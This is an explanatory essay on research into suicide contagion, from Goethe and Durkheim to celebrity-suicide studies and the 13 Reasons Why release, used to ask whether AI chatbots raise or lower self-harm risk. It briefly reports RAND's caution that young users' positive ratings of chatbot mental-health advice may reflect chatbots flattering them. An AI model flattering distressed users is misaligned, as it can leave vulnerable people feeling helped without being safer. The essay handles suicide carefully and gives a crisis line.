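# What research on suicide contagion in the media can say about whether AI chatbots cause or prevent self-harm

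## Suicide contagion and the question asked about chatbots

Suicide contagion is the idea that one suicide, once other people learn of it, can make further suicides more likely. Since the 1970s, researchers have looked for it in the deaths that follow newspaper stories, television dramas and songs. People now ask whether chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language and can keep an exchange going for hours, cause or prevent suicides. Some people have died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, and others say that a chatbot kept them alive. These cases don't show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent, because a person who died after a conversation might have died without it, and a person who credits a chatbot with their survival cannot know what they would otherwise have done.

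Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour. In other countries, a national crisis line, a doctor or the emergency services can help.

Some chatbot users would die by suicide whatever the software did. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021), a review of 108 papers, reports close to 800,000 suicides a year worldwide, or roughly 10 for every 100,000 people. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If those users had the world's average rate, around 90,000 of them would die by suicide in a year without any influence from the chatbot. Their rate is probably different, so this figure only gives a sense of scale. A 1% change in either direction would mean some 900 deaths a year caused or prevented, and nobody could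 detect it by reading individual cases. Each case is also hard to interpret because suicide never has a single cause.

### From Goethe's novel to the Werther effect

The idea of suicide contagion is much older than the statistics on it. Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) ends with its hero's suicide, and rumours soon spread that readers were imitating him. Authorities in Italy, Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book. Nobody knows how many readers did imitate Werther, because reliable suicide counts for the period do not exist. Newspapers tied a small number of individual deaths to the novel, some of them a century later, but wrote far more about the supposed epidemic than about particular people. Modern papers still repeat the epidemic as fact. *Anomie or Imitation?* (Lutter, Roex and Tisch, 2018), for instance, states that Werther's fictional death led to a rise in real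 suicides across Europe.

The first serious argument over suicide contagion took place in France in the 1890s. The sociologist Gabriel Tarde explained much of social life by imitation, the spread of ideas and habits from one person to another. His rival Émile Durkheim regarded imitation as a matter for psychology. In *Suicide* (1897), Durkheim nevertheless listed runs of suicides in barracks, prisons and villages, and wrote that "perhaps no other phenomenon is more readily contagious". But he denied that contagion altered a society's suicide rate, and thought it might have only scattered, individual consequences.

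Durkheim used maps to test whether imitation drove the suicide rate. If it did, a high rate in one district should spread to its neighbours. He found no clear trace of this pattern across France or Europe, and concluded in *Suicide* that there was no reason to forbid publicity about suicides. Borlandi has pointed out that some of the records used in the book came from the Ministry of Justice office that Tarde headed.

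Durkheim's conclusion depended partly on how he defined "imitation". He reserved the word for automatic copying, as when one person yawns because another has. If someone weighs an act before doing it, he argued, the cause is that person's own reasons rather than the example. Abrutyn and Mueller (2014), in *Reconsidering Durkheim’s Assessment of Tarde*, object that Tarde never meant mimicry. In Tarde's account, people acquire ideas mostly through language, interpret them to fit what they already believe, and rarely copy them exactly. They add that Durkheim's crude maps fall short of modern methods for finding clusters. Sociologists nevertheless came to think that Durkheim had won the argument, and they left the matter there for most of the next eighty years.

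The American sociologist David Phillips reported in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974) that suicides in American and British records rose after newspapers publicized a suicide. He called this the Werther effect. Researchers later named the opposite possibility, a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories of people who cope with suicidal crises, the Papageno effect. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who comes through such a crisis.

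The word "contagion" has no settled meaning in research on suicide. *Suicide Contagion* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 340 publications and found that about a fifth used the word to mean a cluster, several suicides close together in time or place. Another 11% gave no clear definition. Using the word for a cluster is circular, because it treats closeness as proof that one death led to another, when a badly run institution or a local economic crisis could produce the same cluster. The comparison with disease is also loose, because no germ passes between people and whatever spreads has to work through what they think and feel.

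Most explanations of suicide contagion begin with identification, in which people in difficulty see themselves in the person who died. Domaradzki distinguishes identifying with someone of the same age or sex from identifying with someone admired, such as a film star. Another proposed mechanism is a change in norms. Lutter and colleagues describe the theory that a practice gains legitimacy when a person of high status adopts it, so a celebrity's death may make suicide seem a more acceptable response to trouble. The third mechanism is that a report may bring a particular method more readily to the mind of someone already at risk. That would fit the results of a meta-analysis that pooled 31 studies, summarized in the introduction to *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*. After extensive reporting of a suicide, suicides overall rose by 13%, and where reports had named the method,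 suicides by that method rose by 30%.

Nobody observes these mechanisms directly, and a famous person's death might also do harm simply by shocking people. Lutter and colleagues tried to separate the explanations using annual suicide rates from 34 countries between 1960 and 2014. Rates rose with the suicides of well-known people but not with unexpected celebrity deaths from accidents, illness or alcohol. This favours imitation over shock, although yearly national figures are an imprecise way to measure effects that may last only weeks.

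A chatbot is usually not reporting anyone's death, so it is far from obvious that the same mechanisms apply to it. But researchers face the same measurement problem in both cases, because they want to know how words affect a rare outcome among a very large number of people, most of whom are not harmed by them.

### Measuring against what would have happened

The effect of an exposure is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. Researchers call what would have happened the counterfactual, and they have to estimate it because nobody can observe it. To estimate the effect of newspaper coverage of suicides in early November 1965, Phillips averaged the American suicide totals for November 1964 and November 1966. This gave an expected 1,652 suicides, which he compared with the 1,710 that occurred in November 1965. The estimate depends on the assumption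 that nothing besides the coverage set that month apart from the same month a year earlier and a year later.

Thinking in counterfactuals also avoids Durkheim's argument about definitions. A person may have reflected for weeks and had many reasons for suicide, but might still have lived if they had never encountered the example. On this view, an influence can matter without being automatic or the only cause.

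A rate ratio is the rate of an outcome with an exposure divided by the rate without it. The 13% rise in the meta-analysis is a rate ratio of 1.13. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.9 means a rate 10% lower.

Chance makes every such estimate uncertain, and a confidence interval shows by how much. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Respondents who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for mental health advice as those who had not, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 3.03. (Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not.) The interval excludes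 1, which would mean no difference, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true odds could be anywhere from slightly higher to about three times as high.

That result also shows why simply comparing users with non-users would mislead. Confounding is the distortion that arises when something else influences both the exposure and the outcome. Here, distress leads people to use chatbots and also raises their risk of self-harm. In an imaginary group of 1,000 young people, 200 are in serious distress. Over a year, 10% of the distressed and 1% of the rest harm themselves, and chatbots have no effect on anyone. If half of the distressed (100 people) and an eighth of the others (another 100) use a chatbot, 11 of the 200 users harm themselves, or 5.5%, compared with 17 of the 800 non-users, or about 2.1%. The rate ratio is 2.6 even though chatbots have no effect in this example. Epidemiologists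 call this confounding by indication, because the condition that puts people at risk is also their reason for seeking the exposure.

A randomized trial reduces confounding by assigning the exposure by chance. When a trial isn't possible, researchers look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes the exposure for reasons unrelated to who is at risk. The classic example is a newspaper strike, which keeps suicide stories out of print. Phillips describes a 1967 study of seven cities that tested whether suicides fall during such strikes and found no evidence that they do. Domaradzki, however, lists newspaper strikes among the few circumstances in which studies did find a protective effect. A natural experiment can remove one source of bias and still be too small or too local to settle the question.

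### Three questions with separate answers

Much of the public argument about chatbots and suicide runs together questions that need different evidence.

Can using a chatbot change anyone's risk of self-harm, for better or worse? Durkheim thought that the example of another person's suicide could. A trial in which conversations reliably changed suicidal thoughts would be strong evidence that chatbots can too, even if it included too few people to measure an effect on deaths.

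The next question is what net effect chatbots have on a population, where harms and benefits offset each other. If chatbots pushed 500 people towards suicide and drew 500 others back from it, they would change those people's risk but leave the national rate the same. Durkheim was addressing this question when he argued that imitation left the rate unchanged, and his dispute with Tarde arose partly from a failure to separate it from the previous question. The net effect also depends on what people would do if they weren't using a chatbot, such as calling a friend or spending the night alone.

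Families and the courts hearing lawsuits against OpenAI are asking whether a chatbot contributed to a particular person's death. Population figures alone are not enough to answer that. If suicides rise from an expected 100 to 113, there are 13 excess deaths, but the totals do not identify which 13 people would otherwise have lived. Evidence of a net benefit would not settle an individual case either. Just as a medicine that saves lives on balance can still kill a patient, a chatbot that helped most distressed users could still have failed one of them badly.

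### How many people turn to chatbots in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week write messages to ChatGPT with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that this share amounts to 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September 2026, gave a figure of 1.2 billion total weekly users. The share may have changed since 2025, so applying it to the new total, which gives 1.8 million people a week, may not produce an accurate count. OpenAI warned when it published the estimates that they "may change materially" as its methods and users changed.

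Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users had such conversations, and that a detector caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 2,500 people, 1,000 of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges in general terms that finding a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false positives. A count based on conversations also has an error in the other direction, because it leaves out suicidal users who never mention being suicidal.

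The best survey figure for young people comes from McBain and colleagues, whose study also supplied the odds ratio above. They found in November 2025 that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had used a chatbot for mental health advice. A similar survey a year earlier found 13.1%, according to the research institute RAND's announcement of the results, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). The question covered advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", so the 19.2% includes much ordinary unhappiness and is not a count of young people at risk of suicide. Of those who had sought such advice, 63% had told nobody. 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but RAND cautions that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter their users, and users can feel helped without being safer.

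These figures measure need. OpenAI's 0.15% reflects what users disclosed during one week, and it would be the same whether those users were safer or in greater danger a month later. A rise in the share could mean that more users were in distress, that distressed people had become more willing to confide in a chatbot, that the detector had improved, or that the conversations were making people worse. Telling these apart would require knowing what happened afterwards to the users and to similar people who never had the conversation.

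## Celebrity suicides and the deaths that follow them

Researchers who study celebrity suicides work from national death counts rather than following individuals, and they seldom know which of the people who died had seen the news.

### Phillips's calculation and its critics

Phillips began with suicides that the *New York Times* reported on its front page between 1947 and 1967. For each one, he calculated an expected number of suicides as he had for November 1965. Using the same month from other years removes seasonal variation, and averaging an earlier year with a later one removes any steady trend. If a comparison month also had a front-page suicide, Phillips used the same month from a year further away. When a story ran after the 23rd, he looked for its effect in the following month.

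American suicides were above the expected number after 26 stories and below it after seven. If the stories had no influence, rises and falls would be equally likely, and 26 or more rises out of 33 would occur by chance only about seven times in 10,000. The biggest rise came in August 1962, after the death of Marilyn Monroe, when there were 1,838 suicides, 12% more than the expected 1,640.5. Counting the following month as well, Phillips calculated just over 2,000 excess suicides for the whole set, about 58 per story.

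The expected number of suicides is the weak point, because averaging two neighbouring years cannot remove the effect of a recession in the year between them. A recession might raise the suicide rate and also drive a few people prominent enough for the front page to suicide. Wasserman's 1984 reanalysis therefore controlled for unemployment and war, and added nine more years of data. *Suicide and the news and information media* (Pirkis, Blood and colleagues, 2018) reports that Wasserman found no overall rise after front-page suicides, but did find one after those of celebrities. Stack repeated the work and found that Wasserman had missed about three-quarters of the celebrity stories. In Stack's analysis, entertainers and politicians were the only celebrities whose suicides had an effect, and ordinary people's suicides had a smaller one. The results depend so much on who counts as a celebrity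 that an analyst's choice of definition can determine whether an effect appears.

In *Same Time, Next Year* (1985), Baron and Reiss argued that the supposed imitation effects were statistical artifacts, produced by peculiarities of the death records, the timing of the media events and the methods of analysis. If publicized events fall in weeks when deaths run high anyway, a before-and-after comparison will make it look as if the events caused the difference. They also complained, as Marsden notes in *Operationalising Memetics*, that without a theory of imitation researchers can reinterpret almost any pattern after the fact. Phillips and Bollen replied the same year in *Same Time, Last Year*, using the subtitle to accuse Baron and Reiss of "selective data dredging for negative findings".

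Studies of television news also disagreed. Phillips and Carstensen, in *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), counted 1,666 suicides by American teenagers in the week or so after 38 national broadcasts, 7% more than the 1,555 expected. Kessler and colleagues, in *Network television news stories about suicide*, gathered a fuller list of broadcasts from 1973 to 1984 and found no reliable association between the broadcasts and adult suicides at any time in those years. They noted that estimates tended to shrink as studies became more comprehensive.

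Jonas may have run the fairest test of Phillips's method, using daily deaths in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Jonas analysed the data twice, once with Phillips's method and once with a more powerful time-series regression. Suicides rose after the deaths of prominent people in both analyses, but the rise was larger with Phillips's method, so his method probably exaggerates a real effect.

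### The 2020 meta-analysis

The 13% rise mentioned earlier applies specifically to the suicides of celebrities. It comes from *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2020). The team screened nearly 1,500 papers and kept 31 that compared suicides before and after real events in the news, with no more than two months of follow-up. They rated 20 of the studies at moderate risk of bias and 11 at serious risk, mostly because of doubts about confounding. The main estimates use the 20 studies at moderate risk.

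| Exposure and outcome | Rate ratio, studies at moderate risk of bias (95% interval) | Rate ratio with serious-risk studies added |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's suicide; all suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18), 14 studies | 1.10 (1.06 to 1.14), 20 studies |
| Celebrity's suicide with the method reported; suicides by that method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44), 11 studies | 1.32 (1.19 to 1.47), 12 studies |
| One more article on suicide of any kind; all suicides | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008), 5 studies | 1.002 (0.999 to 1.005), 9 studies |

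In the celebrity studies the median follow-up was 28 days, so the 13% describes roughly a month of raised risk.

The last row gives the effect of a single extra article, usually on the next day's deaths, so it is on a different scale from the rows above it. It does not prove that ordinary reporting is harmless, though people often read it that way. If every article multiplied the rate by 1.002, fifty more articles would raise it by about 10%. Repeating the calculation with the two ends of the interval gives a range from a 14% fall to a 49% rise. These studies also combined all kinds of articles, including any that might protect people.

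The results of the 14 celebrity studies vary far more than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 83.5%, and statisticians consider about 75% high. Who died seems to explain part of the variation. Studies of entertainers gave a pooled ratio of 1.17, and studies of other celebrities 1.08. Studies of a single celebrity also gave 1.17, and studies of several gave 1.08. The single celebrities were often entertainers, so nobody can tell whether fame made the difference or whether researchers had chosen deaths that seemed to have led to more suicides.

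There were also signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect go unpublished. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues plotted each estimate against its precision. Without such bias, the points should scatter evenly around the average, but studies with results close to no effect seemed to be missing, and a formal test for asymmetry gave a P value of 0.01. A lopsided plot can have other causes, but if unpublished null results are the reason, the true average is below 13%. Three of the 14 studies also concerned the actor Robin Williams, and keeping only the best of those three lowered the ratio to 1.10.

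The average could understate the effect for the most famous people, because it includes studies of regional politicians whom most of the public would not have recognized. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say that celebrity suicides don't have a single true effect the way a drug might. About 10% is a reasonable estimate of the average across past celebrity deaths, but it would be a poor forecast for any particular death.

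### The death of Robin Williams

Robin Williams died by suicide on 11 August 2014, aged 63, after a history of neurological disease, depression and substance misuse. Media around the world covered his death heavily, often against reporting guidelines. Fink and colleagues estimated that American suicides over the following months were about 10% above the number expected from earlier years, and researchers in Canada and Australia found similar increases.

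Fink then studied England and Wales with Pitman and Whitley. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* used an interrupted time series, which forecasts deaths from their earlier pattern and compares the forecast with the actual number. The model used monthly figures from January 2000 to July 2014 to predict 1,949 suicides for the rest of 2014. There were 2,051, which is 5% more but within the range expected from chance, so the researchers reported no evidence of an increase.

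They offer several explanations. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where *Mrs. Doubtfire* earned $0.55 per person, compared with $0.84 in the United States and Canada. British newspapers may have shown more restraint, although other journalists criticized them sharply at the time. Middle-aged men may have had better access to help. Coroners may have recorded some suicides in ways that kept them out of the statistics.

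All of these assume that Britain was different, which the figures do not establish. A 10% rise would have meant about 2,144 deaths, so the actual total was roughly midway between no effect and the effect reported elsewhere. The forecast was also not very precise. For October alone, the model predicted between 355 and 435 deaths if there was no effect, a range of about 10% either side of the middle. The actual number, 457, was above that range, but there was a similar spike the previous October.

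In 2024 a group at Columbia University tried to measure contagion more directly, using data on deaths and crisis helpline calls in a model adapted from the study of infectious disease. Such a model divides the population into people who are thinking about suicide and people who are not, with people moving between the two groups at certain rates. Some of those thinking about suicide call the helpline, and a very small number die. Nobody can observe how many people are thinking about suicide from week to week, so a computer searches for the rates that best reproduce both the calls and the deaths. If the best fit needs a sudden jump in the rate at which people begin to think about suicide, and the jump coincides with a celebrity's death, the researchers attribute it to contagion.

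Including helpline calls as well as deaths is useful because suicidal thoughts are far more common than deaths, so a change in them should show up sooner. But the conclusion depends on a stable relationship between calls and suicidal thinking. News reports of a celebrity's suicide often print the helpline's number, so calls can jump because more people know whom to ring, or because callers are grieving or worried about a friend. A modeller who does not allow for this will mistake help-seeking for contagion. The deaths are a partial check, since publicity for a helpline should not increase them.

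### Daily deaths in South Korea

*The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used the date of every suicide in South Korea from 2005 to 2018, nearly 190,000 deaths, or about 37 a day. Daily data can show whether suicides rose in the days before a celebrity's death or in the days after it, which monthly totals cannot. The study covered the suicides of 13 celebrities (11 entertainers and two politicians). Its regression estimated a separate rate ratio for each of the ten days before and after, controlling for the season, the day of the week, the weather, share prices, unemployment and divorce.

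Ha and Yang found that suicides were 16.4% higher on the day after a celebrity's suicide. Their abstract reports this figure, but it is one of the paper's less certain results, because a 95% interval would just include no change. The evidence for the following days is stronger. The increase reached 28.8% on the fourth day and averaged 19% over ten days, 17% over twenty and 14% over forty. The pattern stayed much the same when Ha and Yang left out each of the 13 celebrity cases in turn, so no single case was responsible for it.

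Ha and Yang included only celebrities whose suicides had each drawn more than 300 online news articles, so their estimate from these 13 deaths describes heavily publicized suicides. Other researchers have chosen cases more loosely, often a single death that people already believed had set off a wave of suicides. If researchers study only the deaths that seem to have had an effect, their studies will almost always find one.

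Fu and Chan (2013) tried to avoid this in *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*. They searched the archives of two South Korean broadcasters and three newspapers for the suicides of entertainers between 2003 and 2009. They also found 13, though not the same 13 as Ha and Yang. Three fell within one week and were counted as a single incident, which left 11. A significant rise in suicides followed only three of the 11. The largest by far followed the three deaths in October 2008, to which Fu and Chan used their model to attribute 149 additional suicides. Four of the other estimates were below zero.

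Fu and Chan's results do not rule out an effect from the other eight deaths, because their method would usually have missed an effect of ordinary size. South Korea averaged about 235 suicides a week in those years, so a 13% rise would have been about 31 deaths, and the margin of error for each incident was around 40 deaths in either direction. A simple average of their 11 estimates is 25 extra deaths in the week, or about 11%. Without October 2008, the average falls to 13 deaths, or about 5%. Fu and Chan mention the global financial crisis, which was under way that month, as a possible contributor.

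Pirkis and colleagues report a similar figure from a much larger set of cases. Ueda and colleagues studied 109 celebrity suicides in Japan between 1989 and 2010, also using daily data. Suicides rose by about 5% on the day of the reports and stayed at about that level for ten days. The typical celebrity suicide may therefore have a much smaller effect than the famous examples suggest.

### Four signs of a causal effect

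Recorded suicides could rise after a celebrity's death for reasons other than the publicity. Another event that month might have caused the rise. Coroners with a famous case on their minds might have classified more doubtful deaths as suicides. People who would have died soon anyway might have died a few weeks earlier. To help separate these possibilities, researchers can look at the timing of the rise, the amount of coverage, how closely those who died later resembled the celebrity, and whether they used the same method.

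Phillips found no excess suicides in the month before a story. When a story appeared in the first half of a month, 98% of the two-month excess fell in that month, compared with 47% when it appeared later in the month. This is the pattern expected if the deaths followed the news. Bollen and Phillips confirmed this with daily American data in *Imitative Suicides* (1982). Suicides rose only after television reports, probably for no more than ten days. The argument depends on accurate dates. Phillips had also reported that suicides in television soap operas led to real deaths, but Kessler and Stipp showed in *The Impact of Fictional Television Suicide Stories on U.S. Fatalities* (1984) that he had misdated eight of the 13 episodes. With a more precise method, they found no effect.

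Ha and Yang likewise found nothing unusual in the ten days before a celebrity's death. As a placebo test, they also moved the dates of the deaths 30, 60 and 90 days later, and the effect disappeared. This test is weaker than it looks, because their own averages imply that suicides were still about 11% above normal between the 21st and 40th days, so a false date 30 days later should have shown an increase. Their single-day estimates are too imprecise to detect a rise of that size.

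The absence of an earlier rise in suicides counts against the idea that coroners were reclassifying deaths. Officials often decide on a cause some time after a death, so a news story that swayed them would also have raised the count for the days just before it appeared. Phillips also checked whether recorded accidents and homicides fell, as they should have if officials were recording some of those deaths as suicides instead. He reported no sign of a drop, though he left the full analysis for a later paper.

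The timing of deaths after a story can only partly show whether the story hastened deaths that would have happened anyway. If it merely hastened deaths that were about to happen, a dip should follow the rise. Phillips saw no such dip in the following months, and the South Korean figures were still raised on average over forty days. Fu and Chan suspected that deaths had been brought forward in one case. In December 2008, after the exceptional October, another entertainer's suicide was followed by a week with about 36 fewer deaths than expected, although this could be due to chance. So publicity does more than hasten deaths by a few weeks, but Phillips conceded that he could not tell whether it had hastened some of them by years.

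Phillips grouped suicide stories by how many days they spent on the front page of the New York *Daily News*. The average number of suicides above the expected level rose from about 25 for stories that never appeared there to 29, 35, 83 and 198 for those that ran for one, two, three and four days. The last two figures are weak evidence, because the three-day group contains only two people and the four-day group only Monroe. Hittner reanalysed the data in 2005, allowing for the correlation between expected and observed suicides, and found no link between publicity and the size of the increase.

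Later evidence on the amount of coverage is also mixed. In Ha and Yang's data, suicides with at least 1,200 news articles had a larger effect than those with fewer. But in Fu and Chan's study, the two incidents with the most stories about a single person, more than 2,200 each in a week, had no significant effect. News reports linked one of those deaths to a sex scandal, which may have discouraged people from identifying with the woman who died.

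Coverage can be a result of suicides as well as a cause, since editors may run more stories in months with more suicides. Ishii tested for this in Japan by checking whether headlines or deaths came first. Headlines came first nationally, but in the Tokyo area each seemed to influence the other.

Newspaper strikes avoid this problem, and the conflicting accounts of them mentioned earlier concern different studies. Motto, who ran the seven-city study, later examined a 268-day strike in Detroit and did find a fall in suicides among women, especially those under 35. Two other researchers found no overall fall during a 140-day strike in New York, but they also found a lower rate among women under 35. The lower rate among young women in both cities deserves some weight, although they were only one of several groups in which a fall could have appeared.

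**Similarity to the person who died.** Suicides rose more among people who resembled the celebrity, a pattern that a recession or a cold month should not produce. In South Korea, where most of the celebrities were young or middle-aged entertainers, Ha and Yang found that suicides rose by an average of 34% over ten days among people aged 10 to 29 but did not rise among those over 70. Both sexes reacted more strongly to the death of a celebrity of their own sex, and this difference was marked among women. In Australia, the increase after Williams's death was especially clear among men aged 45 to 64.

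Researchers who test enough subgroups will always find some match by chance. Fu and Chan guarded against this by requiring much stronger evidence for subgroups than for the whole population. Even by that standard, after all three celebrity suicides that were followed by a significant increase in suicides, the increase was clear among people of the celebrity's sex and age group.

Grief would produce the same pattern, because a celebrity's admirers tend to be like the celebrity. Researchers test this explanation by looking at famous people who died in other ways. Phillips examined the deaths of eight American presidents and found that suicides rose after five and fell after three, which is close to what chance would give. Ha and Yang did the same with ten deaths from accidents and illness and found an average change in suicides of −3%, not distinguishable from zero. The comparison is imperfect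 because four of the ten people were 60 or older, including two in their eighties, but the result agrees with those from the 34 countries described earlier.

In the 2020 meta-analysis, suicides by the method the celebrity had used rose by 30%, more than twice the overall increase. General economic or seasonal causes would not favour one method over the others. Substitution, in which people who would have died anyway choose a different method because they have just read about it, could also explain the larger rise for that method, but substitution alone would not increase the total number of suicides, which also rose.

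The South Korean figures allow a rough check on how much substitution takes place. After the suicides of nine celebrities who had used the same method, deaths by that method rose by an average of 43% over ten days. Because the method accounted for about half of the country's suicides, this rise alone would increase the total by about 22%. The total actually rose by 19%, measured over all 13 celebrities. Ha and Yang found no significant rise in deaths by other methods, and the small gap between 22% and 19% suggests that those deaths fell only slightly, if at all. Most of the additional deaths by the celebrity's method therefore added to the total rather than replacing deaths by other methods.

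None of these comparisons shows that the people who died had heard the news. Critics have often accused Phillips of the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what individuals did from national totals. A few researchers have examined individual cases. After a popular television reporter in Quebec died by suicide in January 1999, researchers read 79 coroners' files from the next three weeks and found direct evidence of his influence in ten. In Hong Kong, suicide notes or police records in 13 cases from 2003 mentioned a singer who had died that April. Fu and Chan cite a survey of South Koreans who had survived a suicide attempt after a singer's death. In that survey, 89% of participants had seen reports of the death, and a quarter of participants said the news had influenced them. This evidence shows that the news reached people in crisis and mattered to some of them, but it cannot show who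 would have lived without it.

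## The release of 13 Reasons Why

On 31 March 2017, Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about Hannah Baker, a 17-year-old who dies by suicide and leaves recordings for the people she holds responsible. The last episode showed her death in detail. *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse et al., 2020) reports that the makers thought a disturbing scene would deter viewers from suicide. Suicide prevention organizations immediately objected to the scene and to the suggestion that asking for help is useless. Netflix added stronger warnings in May 2017 and cut the scene in 2019.

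The release was a natural experiment with some advantages over a celebrity's suicide. Netflix had no reason to pick a month when teenagers were in unusual danger. The character was fictional and the actress little known, so neither fame nor grief for a real person could easily explain a rise in self-harm. The intended audience was young, so researchers could predict which age group should react. Exposure also came suddenly. Netflix does not publish viewing figures that would show this, so Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, used social media posts as a substitute. Of the Twitter users who mentioned the series between April and June, 84% first did so in April.

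The series became available across the country on the same day, so no American teenagers without access could serve as a comparison group. Researchers had to use earlier data on teenagers to estimate what would have happened without the series.

### Forecasting a month without the series

The usual way to study the show's effect is an interrupted time series, the method also used to study Robin Williams's death in England and Wales. The clearest example is *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm* (Felton, 2023). Felton counted visits to American emergency departments for deliberate self-harm by girls aged 10 to 19, using a national survey that covers about 30 million emergency visits a year. Fewer than 1% of these self-harm visits typically end in death, and not all follow a suicide attempt.

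Felton started with the monthly counts from January 2006 to March 2017, before the series could have had much effect. The counts have a regular yearly pattern, with a dip in December and a jump in January. A forecasting model uses such patterns, together with the latest figures, to predict the next month. For April 2017 it predicted about 9,163 visits. The survey's estimate for that month was 10,460, and the difference is the estimated effect of the release:

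10,460 − 9,163 = 1,297 extra visits, or 14%.

The forecast estimates how many visits there would have been without the show's release, so any error in it carries over to the estimated effect. Its 95% interval runs from about 8,500 to 9,830 visits. Subtracting both ends from the 10,460 observed visits gives an effect of between 634 and 1,965 additional visits, or an increase of 6.5% to 23%.

Comparing April with an earlier month would have been much less reliable. April had 1,010 more visits than March but 2,361 more than February, so the estimated increase would have depended on which month the researcher chose. Visits also usually rise from February to March and fall from March to April, so the forecast for April was lower than the March figure of 9,450. Felton found only one other year, 2013, in which visits rose from March to April.

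The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model would have predicted the April count correctly if Netflix had not released the series. Felton says this assumption "will virtually always be violated in practice", because nobody knows the true process behind the counts, and that the useful question is how large the error might be. The second is that nothing else changed at the same time. But a song that named a crisis line came out on 28 April, and a well-known rock singer died by suicide in May. If another event changed the number of visits, the estimate would include that change in the effect of *13 Reasons Why*.

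### The dispute over deaths

Before Felton's study, researchers had disagreed for several years about whether the series led to more deaths. Bridge and colleagues used national death records from January 2013 to December 2017. Their regression allowed for a steady trend, a yearly cycle and a sudden step in April 2017. Among people aged 10 to 17, suicides increased by 29% at that step, with an interval from 9% to 53%. They found no clear step in suicides among older people or in homicides, which they used as a negative control because other social changes might affect homicides but the series should not.

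The researchers had expected girls to react more strongly than boys because the main character is a girl. Instead, they found a 35% increase among boys (12% to 64%) and a 15% increase among girls that could be due to chance (from an 11% fall to a 50% rise). The paper describes the rise as restricted to boys, which became the most criticized part of the result. But the figures do not establish a difference between the sexes. The boys' rate ratio divided by the girls' is about 1.17, with an interval of roughly 0.85 to 1.62, so boys and girls may have reacted equally.

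The monthly counts are too small to settle the matter. In an average month before the release, about 36 girls of this age died by suicide. A 14% rise, like the one in emergency visits, would mean five more deaths, and the count often varies by six in either direction by chance alone.

Bridge and colleagues also forecast deaths for the rest of 2017 and found 195 more than predicted between April and December, with an interval of 168 to 222. This interval is far too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be for a direct count of 195 events, but the 195 is the gap between a forecast and a total of about 1,350 deaths. Chance variation in that total alone would add a margin of about 70 either way, and errors in the forecast would widen the range further.

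Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues looked at a slightly older group, aged 10 to 19, using monthly deaths from 1999 onwards. From April to June, they found 66 extra deaths among males, an increase of 12%, and 37 among females, an increase of 22%. Adults showed no clear change. The rises for April alone were less certain, because when the researchers transformed the data to reduce the influence of extreme months, the rise in each sex could be explained by chance.

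The extra deaths were mostly by a different method from the one shown in the series, so they lack the match in method that helped make the celebrity studies more convincing. Too few people died by the method shown for the researchers to analyse those deaths. The researchers also pointed out that death records exclude people who survived, so imitation of the method might show up in hospital data instead.

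Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, used the same 60 months of data as Bridge and colleagues but removed the long-term trend differently. Romer also removed autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to have related figures. The April rise among boys remained, but there was an equally large rise in March, before the release, and no overall increase from April to June.

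| Analysis | How the researchers estimated the expected number | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues, ages 10–17 | Steady trend and yearly cycle, from 2013 | 35% rise in April | 15% rise in April, compatible with chance |
| Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, ages 10–19 | Model of monthly and yearly changes, from 1999 | 12% rise, April to June | 22% rise, April to June |
| Romer, ages 10–17 | Trend fitted through all of 2013–2017 (curved for boys), no yearly cycle | Rise in April, no larger than in March | Rise in April, compatible with chance |

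Estimates for the later months of 2017 depend most on the shape of the trend used in the model. Bridge and colleagues extended a straight line from earlier years and counted deaths above it as excess deaths after the release. Romer fitted a curve to the boys' figures for all five years. The suicide rate among males aged 15 to 19 rose by 21% between 2016 and 2017, according to *No Clear Evidence of Increase in Adolescent Suicide After ‘13 Reasons Why’* (2020), a news release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where Romer works. A curve can follow such an acceleration, but a straight line will fall below it and leave a gap that looks like an effect of the series.

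Although the straight line can exaggerate a lasting effect, Romer's curve can hide one, because Romer fitted it to the nine months after the release as well as the months before. If the series did have a lasting effect, the curve would bend upwards to follow the extra deaths and make them look like part of the trend.

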